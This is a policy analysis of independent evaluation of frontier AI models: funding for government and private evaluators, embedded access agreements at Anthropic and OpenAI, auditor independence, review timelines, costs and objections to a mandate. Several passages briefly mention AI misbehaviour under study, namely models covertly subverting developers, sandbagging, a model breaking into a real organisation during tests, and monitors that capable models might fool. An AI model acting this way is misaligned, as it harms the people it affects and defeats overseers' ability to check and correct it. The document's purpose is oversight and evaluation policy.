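| EU AI Office | Can appoint experts | Can appoint experts | European Union | Depends partly on outside expertise |
| METR | Not its focus | Not its focus | Donors | Needs developers' consent for deep access |
| SecureBio | Not its field | Yes | Nonprofit | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish on its models |
| Apollo Research | Not its focus | Not its focus | Usually the developers it evaluates | Also sells a monitoring product |
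| Irregular | Yes | Not its field | Developers | About 45 employees, and a recent accident |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Planned work for Anthropic | Not stated | Commercial contracts | Its parent's business with Anthropic |

### CAISSI's budget and METR's

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found CAISSI in poor condition on 8 November. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

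Two former officials also told Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a better-funded centre might still find it hard to publish a result that embarrassed a company the president favoured. Congress could reduce that danger at little expense by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation.

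METR has no such shortage of money. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, about seven times CAISSI's annual budget. Two years earlier it announced a $17 million share of a grant in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The comparison is a little unfair, because donors may spread their commitments over several years and CAISSI can call on experts from other agencies.

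Josh Gottheimer's case for using the NSA is that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government. METR's fundraising weakens part of that case, because it shows that a private organisation can raise more money than the government has given its own civilian testing centre. But METR plans to spend its money on subjects such as autonomous AI agents, AI systems that improve AI systems, and incident investigations. The private evaluators who specialise in hacking and biology appear from outside to be smaller, and Gottheimer may be right that they could not yet test every covered model.

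His point about clearances is stronger, but the government can solve that problem. It already clears the staff of defence contractors, and it could process evaluators' clearances while it considers their licences. The evaluators would also need secure rooms and computers, which take time and money to set up.

An evaluator also has to keep developers' secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material only a few of its staff may see. It disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Government agencies have had worse leaks. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking tool that leaked from the NSA.

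### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and to let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that as recently as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval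 over the full text of reports. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers signed a letter from evaluators that demanded evaluators' control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

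Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the architecture is off limits because the evaluators may also work for other developers and Anthropic fears leaks. Anthropic generally tries to share such details when they really matter, after an internal check. For the same reason, METR keeps the embedded team separate from the rest of its staff, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. As a result, most of METR's staff can't check the embedded team's evidence before METR publishes.

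Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to stay even if the bank dislikes the examiner's report. AI companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press points out.

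METR is also the only evaluator with these rights at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions METR accepts. Only METR has the top tier's employee-like access.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic's outside reviewer for one of the two dangers a mandate would cover has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. It wants to approve new evaluators' first reports while they learn how its models work, which is understandable for a tester that might misread unfamiliar data. But that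 reason seems weak in SecureBio's case, because it has tested models for years and has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

The planned work with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, covers model evaluations and adversarial testing, which are closer to what a mandate would address. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. If the report is correct, it is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition.

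### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements, each with different terms, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These include saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

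Apollo has published the most about its own arrangement. It will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's announcement (quoted at length in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), the team will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

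Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in August, for example, Apollo could check the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps mistaken remarks out of public reports, but if OpenAI won't confirm the August gap and the logs no longer exist, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

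METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges that the work will be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests and will have access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

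Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps fix a training run shouldn't also certify the result.

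| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Covert subversion by models | Misaligned behaviour in one training run, and probably a test of monitoring |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, training data and records | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the run |
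| Conversations with staff | Much as with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must know about substantive talks with others | Not stated |
| Payment | None | Apollo generally asks for market rates | None |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports; staff remarks need confirmation | After redaction |

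Critics quickly pointed to Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the broadcaster NPR, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

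OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

OpenAI's critics are right that Apollo's access is not employee-like, because an employee doesn't need permission to have a conversation about work. But the narrow scope helps in one way, because Apollo has four definite claims to confirm or refute in four months, while a team with unrestricted access might spend that time working out where to look. The terms also look better than those of June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

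For a mandate on cyber and biological weapons, what outside evaluators examine matters more than whether they can read Slack messages. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. At both companies, then, the outsiders with the deepest access are examining whether models misbehave, and no outsider has comparable access to examine how much the models would help an attacker.

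### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had already raised doubts about its commitment when it fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio.

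According to the same report, OpenAI says the November agreements are a first stage that it intends to build on. This addresses the assessors' access but doesn't settle why the company fired the three. Their concern about evaluators doesn't prove that they were fired over it, either. Korbak's criticism of the access terms is easier to check than any claim about OpenAI's motives, and Apollo's published terms largely support his criticism.

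The dismissals could make evaluations harder, whatever the reason for them. Von Arx says interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Employees will be more careful about what they say if they suspect that the last people to work closely with outsiders lost their jobs for it. A mandate could protect anyone who gives an evaluator truthful information, and could let evaluators interview staff without a manager present, which METR has also proposed. A company could still dismiss people for other reasons, but it would have to be ready to show what those reasons were.

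### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator's access determines how confident it can be that the company isn't hiding something. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) grade this confidence with four AI Assurance Levels.

At level 1, outside evaluators test particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and have to take much of what the company tells them on trust. This is roughly what the best of them did when the paper came out. At level 2, the audit covers the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use, and the auditors see enough confidential material to check the company's important statements for themselves. Level 3 requires deeper access over a longer period, so the company would find it difficult to mislead the auditors. At level 4, the auditors verify the company's conduct continuously and can rule out serious deception. Governments that distrusted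 each other would want this certainty before relying on a treaty.

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks like a move towards level 2, though only for the risks METR studies. Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is probably closer to level 1, because OpenAI decides which staff and records Apollo's team can access.

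Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible because the necessary tools and institutions don't exist. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that it had seen every important model, that the company had disclosed every large computing job, and that nobody had edited the logs. It would have to do this without leaking the company's secrets.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that outside evaluators still depend on the company to give them complete records. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. They noticed the gaps because the missing material left traces, which a company that wanted to deceive them could have tried to remove.

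Even a complete record may be too large for auditors to read in full. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Auditors therefore use AI agents for much of the reading, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as writing that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Better reading tools would help at every level, but level 4 would need tools that a capable model couldn't fool.

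### What evaluators depend on

METR goes further than most evaluators to avoid depending on AI companies for money. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies do give it large amounts of free computing, which would be expensive to replace.

An outside evaluator also needs companies to give it access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced what they drafted, edited and redacted. The need for access can influence a report in this way even without any payment. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators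 know their privileged access "comes at a cost."

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should become a normal industry and that those who commission the work should pay a fair price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

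These are good rules, but an evaluator would still want the developer to hire it again. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from the developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the next three years' work from 10% to 40%. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator an average of $4.5 million in revenue (0.3 × $15 million), even though no fee depended on the result.

### Taking payment and choice away from the developer

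The usual remedy is a levy. The regulator would charge every covered developer and use the money to pay the evaluators, so that no evaluator billed the company it examined. If the covered companies had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, ten times CAISSI's budget. The FRONTIER Act would instead have each developer pay its own IVO, but the Act's sponsors could add a levy without changing what the IVO examines.

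A levy does little if the developer can still choose its evaluator. Suppose there are five licensed evaluators, each with an independent 30% chance of approving an inadequate safety programme. If the regulator assigns one at random, the programme has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the most lenient, that chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the IVO, so it could shop around like this unless the licensing rules prevented it.

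Good experimental evidence supports assigning auditors to companies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

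The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the assignment or the repeated measurements mattered most. An AI evaluation is also harder to repeat than a reading from a chimney. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators. If only two organisations can run a good biology test, developers will know which evaluators to expect, and the regulator can't easily suspend either. The regulator could begin by assigning cyber evaluators, since there are probably more of them, and use the levy to pay for new biology teams.

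Assignment also needs a legal right of access, because a developer could otherwise obstruct an evaluator it hadn't chosen. The FRONTIER Act would enforce that right by penalising a very large developer for every day it refused to give its IVO access. None of this autumn's voluntary agreements, as the companies and evaluators have described them, includes anything similar.

### Other business and future jobs

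Financial auditing shows what can happen when an auditor sells other services to the same client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

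Such a ban would affect several AI evaluators. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. If a developer bought Watcher, Apollo could be assessing safeguards it had sold. Accenture would have a similar problem with safeguards it develops with Anthropic, as would Goodfire with training runs it has helped debug.

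The ban on selling other products should probably cover only sales to the companies an evaluator evaluates, as it does in accounting. If the law barred evaluators from all other business, some would give up evaluating, because their other products may earn more. Apollo already calls evaluations its second priority, behind research into how scheming arises. Under the narrower rule, Apollo could sell its product Watcher to banks and still evaluate OpenAI, but it could not both evaluate OpenAI and sell to it.

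Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they are evaluating. Sarbanes-Oxley makes a company wait a year before hiring a member of its audit team as, for example, chief financial officer. A similar cooling-off period for AI would stop a lead evaluator from joining a developer within a year of assessing it. AI companies pay far more than nonprofits, so the rule might deter good people from becoming evaluators. Limiting it to those who sign the report would help, and the levy could pay part of their salary while they wait.

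Developers have proposed a different restriction, that an evaluator embedded at one company shouldn't work at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but with so few evaluators, fewer companies would get a good one. It would also prevent comparisons, because an evaluator confined to one company could not tell whether that company's monitoring was unusually weak. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR saw internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same weeks. Separate teams within one evaluator, like METR's at Anthropic, seem a better way to protect secrets, provided that a few senior people can see each team's conclusions.

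### Who checks the evaluators

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded mostly by fees on listed companies, to inspect auditors. Its inspectors check an auditor's files to see whether the evidence supported the opinion. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the problem in ordinary ones. Still, AI evaluators lack the century of practice and settled standards that financial auditors have, so a regulator should expect many of their early reports to be poor.

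Aircraft certification shows the risk of delegating work that the overseer can't check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House committee found that the FAA had not understood the flight-control software involved well enough, and that Boeing had withheld important information about it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and made it unlawful for their managers to interfere with them.

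An IVO would be more independent than those engineers because its staff wouldn't work for the developer. But the government could lose the ability to judge an IVO's report, much as the FAA lost track of Boeing's software. The Under Secretary of Commerce, who would license the IVOs, would need staff who could rerun an IVO's test to find out whether it had been done properly.

CAISSI would be the obvious place for those staff. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own evaluators. A good answer would be for CAISSI to run the classified tests that private evaluators can't, and to repeat a sample of their work, chosen without notice. If CAISSI repeated two of every ten IVO assessments a year, each would have a one in five chance of being checked. An IVO that missed a danger CAISSI then found would have to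 explain why, and might lose its licence. But that threat would not be believable while CAISSI has no permanent director and publishes nothing.

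## Time, cost and the case against a mandate

A 30-day review gives an evaluator about 21 working days. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). In practice evaluators get much less time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators have rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

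A draft of the June executive order would have invited developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. The White House cut this to 30 days after companies argued that the longer period would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, the lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That is ten working days, half of what the European Code considers appropriate.

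### What fits into 30 days

| Test | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Minutes to hours | Typical length of such tests |
| Cyber ranges, ten attempts on each | Two or three days, if the attempts run side by side | Assumed; OpenAI's long browser attack with GPT-6 Astra took 41 hours |
| Search for sandbagging | One to two weeks for three or four people | 160 person-hours in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, which still failed |
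| Attack on the safeguards | About three weeks | Time two outsiders spent on OpenAI's internal monitoring |
| Written or computer tasks with novices | Four to six weeks | Assumed, mostly for recruitment; the tasks took up to 13 hours per person |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Eight weeks of sessions, eight months until publication | Hong and colleagues' trial |

The laboratory trial is too slow to keep up with AI development. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead in AI capability changed hands about every seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would have changed about five times between the trial's first session and its publication.

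The cyber and safeguard tests can fit in the time allowed only if the evaluator has them ready on the first day and runs them in parallel. If the developer gets ten days to object to a draft report, about 14 working days remain for testing, analysis and writing, which is too short for a three-week attack on the safeguards. The American AI Security Act allows one 30-day extension, and evaluators would probably ask for it on most models that are new or close to a threshold.

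### How many reviews at once

The average number of reviews under way is

reviews per year × days per review / 365

Suppose six developers each release five covered models a year, which makes 30 reviews. At 30 days each, an average of 2.5 reviews are under way at any time. If every review uses the extension, the average is 4.9.

If releases came at random, an agency with staff for three simultaneous 30-day reviews would be overloaded about 24% of the time. With staff for four, it would be overloaded about one day in ten. If reviews took 60 days, an agency with staff for seven would still be overloaded about one day in eight. Real releases probably cluster more than random ones would, because companies respond to each other's launches.

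These peaks matter because, under both the American AI Security Act and OpenAI's June proposal, a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline. Khan objects that such a rule constrains developers least when the agency is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Her version seems better if the extension has a firm end, since an agency could otherwise hold back a model indefinitely by never finishing its evaluation.

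Reviewing modified models could add far more work than reviewing new ones. The American AI Security Act would repeat the review after each substantial modification, and nobody knows how many updates will count as substantial.

| Substantial modifications per release (assumed) | Reviews a year | Under way, 30 days each | Under way, 60 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
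| 2 | 90 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 150 | 12.3 | 24.7 |

With four modifications per release, the average would be only 4.1 if each modified version got a five-day check instead of a full review. The workload therefore depends more on the rule for modifications than on the number of developers.

### What it would cost

Nobody appears to have published the full cost of one evaluation, so any estimate has to combine known prices with guesses. The estimate below assumes that each review occupies ten people full time, that another 30 people only build tests, and that each person costs $400,000 a year including overheads.

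For computing, it uses UK AISI's price of $85 for a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. A review would include:

- ten attempts on each of three cyber ranges, at the normal budget and again at ten times that budget ($28,050)
- five attempts at each of 226 exploit challenges, the number in Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark ($96,050)
- 299 attempts at one critical task, enough to rule out a success rate above 1% if all of them fail ($25,415).

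That comes to about $150,000. Testing both the ordinary and the helpful-only version doubles it to $300,000. The estimate also includes two laboratory trials a year, each with 860 participants and the same cost per person as Hong and colleagues' trial.

| Annual cost | 30-day reviews | 60-day reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers (40 or 70 people) | $16 million | $28 million |
| Test builders | $12 million | $12 million |
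| Computing | $9 million | $9 million |
| Laboratory trials | $21 million | $21 million |
| Total | $58 million | $70 million |

With four full reviews of modified versions for every release, the 30-day total would be about $140 million. If new models cost five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6, computing costs would rise to $45 million, more than the combined cost of reviewers and test builders. Khan expects computing to be comparatively cheap and thinks the main constraints are a shortage of experts, who can earn more in industry, and the cost of classified computing environments, which is not included in the table.

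Khan reports that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISSI, then called CAISI, and Sexton wants at least that much. That sum would cover either column of the table, but the centre's present budget, which Associated Press puts at $10 million a year and Sexton at $15 million, would cover neither. At $400,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Those 25 people could carry out two reviews at a time, with five of them left to build tests.

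### Ways to save time

Evaluators could start before the model is finished. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 experts advising California's governor recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. An evaluator who had tested a version saved two months before release would know on which tasks the model was close to a threshold, and could spend the final review on those. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Even developers' own testing can be loosely scheduled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company no credit for evaluation frequency, because the company "typically" repeats its tests as a model nears or completes training and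 does not tie them to a fixed interval of time or computing.

Early results can also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation. So early testing can shorten the final review but can't replace it.

Standing test suites save design and debugging time, which short evaluations lack most. The 30 test builders in the estimate would prepare cyber ranges and new software flaws before a model arrived for review. Most of that work would serve all 30 reviews, though the builders would have to replace tests as models learned to pass them or found the answers.

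The largest saving would come from rules about when an earlier result still holds. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough for minor updates, with deeper access for models that could be much more capable. OpenAI's proposal would set thresholds for re-evaluating later versions. The European Code makes an exception for models "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. But if a benchmark is easy for both models, comparable scores are weak evidence that they are similarly safe.

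A rule could require a five-day check on a fixed set of difficult tests after every substantial modification. A full review would follow if any score rose by more than, say, five percentage points, or if the developer loosened a safeguard, added a powerful tool or planned to publish the weights. The evaluator should compare each version with the last one that had a full review. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could add four points each, or 40 in total, without triggering a review.

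Allied governments could also accept each other's results. If the United States, Britain and the EU each reviewed the same 30 models, they would carry out 90 reviews and reach much the same findings three times. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have already tested models jointly, and UK AISI has several times CAISI's budget. A government relying on a foreign result would need access to the test records and details of the exact model version, settings and amount of computing used. Classified tests would be harder to share.

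It isn't clear whether American policy allows such sharing. The administration has not published its voluntary framework, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since one badly built test could mislead three governments. Each government could guard against this by repeating a tenth of the others' tests.

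Slow biological trials need their own schedule. A trial could begin every six months with the newest models and give the regulator a confidential result three months later. The latest laboratory evidence would then always concern models between three and nine months old, whereas in December 2026 it concerned models more than a year old. The regulator would use each result to adjust the weight it gave the written tests, and could require stronger safeguards on models already on sale.

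### Delay, and what it costs defenders

The administration defends a voluntary system mainly on grounds of speed. Its order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order commits the administration to working with industry to deploy the best technology rapidly against threats. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

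Those hospitals are the best argument against a waiting period. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is how long defenders can use a new closed model before attackers can download an equivalent. A 30-day delay that also applied to defenders would take away between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

The remedy is to give vetted defenders access to the model while the review continues. Sexton proposes releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. The voluntary order also staggers access, but the government may have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A mandate with early access for defenders could therefore get the model to them sooner than the voluntary system does. This would work only if small hospitals, or companies that protect them, were among the first to get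 access.

Sexton concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while AI companies release models every few months. A firm deadline addresses this problem. The estimates above suggest that an agency with $100 million a year could usually meet one, while an agency with $10 million could not.

### Small firms and unfinished tests

The Cato Institute warns that detailed mandates can hurt smaller businesses and entrench established ones. Khan describes audits and pre-release tests as a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading companies. By the estimate above, a 30-day review without the laboratory trials costs about $1.2 million. A company that spends $100 million a year and releases one model would pay 1.2% of its spending. One that spends $10 billion and releases five would pay 0.06%, so the smaller company would pay 20 times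 as large a share.

Supporters would exempt small firms. CNA reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, would apply the mandate only to companies above a minimum level of spending or revenue. That protects most startups, but not one that has just passed the threshold. A levy based on revenue would spread the fees more fairly. Neither measure helps a company with a single product that must wait a month for its first income while larger rivals keep selling their older models.

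Khan's doubts about the tests are harder to answer. She is concerned about the lack of agreed methods. She also worries that if an official institution relies on standards shaped by industry, an industry preference could look like a government judgement. The public might then trust an approved model more than the evidence justifies.

Refusing to mandate tests wouldn't improve them. Developers already use the same immature tests to decide on releases, and outsiders can at least check how they ran them. Congress could phase in the requirement. Evaluators would first test every covered model and publish the results with their limitations. A bad result could block a release only after the method behind it had proved reliable. Congress should also keep state laws in force until the federal system works, because Khan warns that replacing them earlier could leave a period with no working rules.

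### A power to block, in political hands

Cato objects most strongly to giving the government power over releases. It fears an "FDA for AI" that would threaten speech as well as innovation, and prefers flexible, voluntary standards from NIST. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration could misuse this power by demanding concessions from companies that can't earn money from a model without official approval.

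Critics of the current administration share this fear. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats.

Supporters can reply that the government already has this power in practice, without clear rules. After the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It launched this limited preview on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

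The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process "almost vibes-based" and blamed a lack of preparation and expert hiring. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of company-specific interventions by a White House that opposes AI regulation.

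Just Security argues that a compulsory approval system would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop one that lacked it. A statute could also limit the officials it empowers. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in such limits after what happened in June, but they would also protect its rivals. The Center for American Progress suggests compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to override the president.

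These limits would make abuse harder, though a judge would still depend heavily on the government's technical evidence. The objection is also weak against a duty to test and publish, because an agency that can't block a release has much less leverage. OpenAI's proposal takes this approach. Its drawback, as Khan points out, is that nothing would stop a company from releasing a model after a bad result. How much power to give officials depends on whether one worries more about a president who abuses a veto or a developer that ignores a warning. A veto that needs a judge's approval and expires after a fixed time seems a reasonable compromise.

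### Leaks and development abroad

A mandate would give more outsiders access to companies' secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters learns how to get past those filters, and that some technical outputs can reveal a model's architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

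The staffing estimate shows how easily that could happen. If 40 reviewers handle 30 reviews a year in teams of ten, each reviewer sees seven or eight models a year, often from competing companies. Giving each of the six developers its own team would take 60 people and cost another $8 million, and each team would be busy less than half the time. Charnock and colleagues also recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and models that stay on the developer's servers. These measures are common in other industries and would cost much less than separate teams.

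The last objection is that tests would drive development abroad or help foreign rivals. RANE's analysts think the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage in developing and selling competing models. But a company couldn't escape a well-written law just by moving. Sexton's version would cover any laboratory that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, wherever it trained the model.

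A fixed delay also doesn't accumulate. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks and waits 30 days each time still releases one every ten weeks, as long as it keeps training the next model during the review. Its customers get each model a month later than they otherwise would. That is a disadvantage when foreign rivals face no review, but a month is much less than the four to seven months by which open models, the best of them Chinese, trailed in cyber. The objection would be far stronger against reviews without deadlines, or against a law that stopped training during them.
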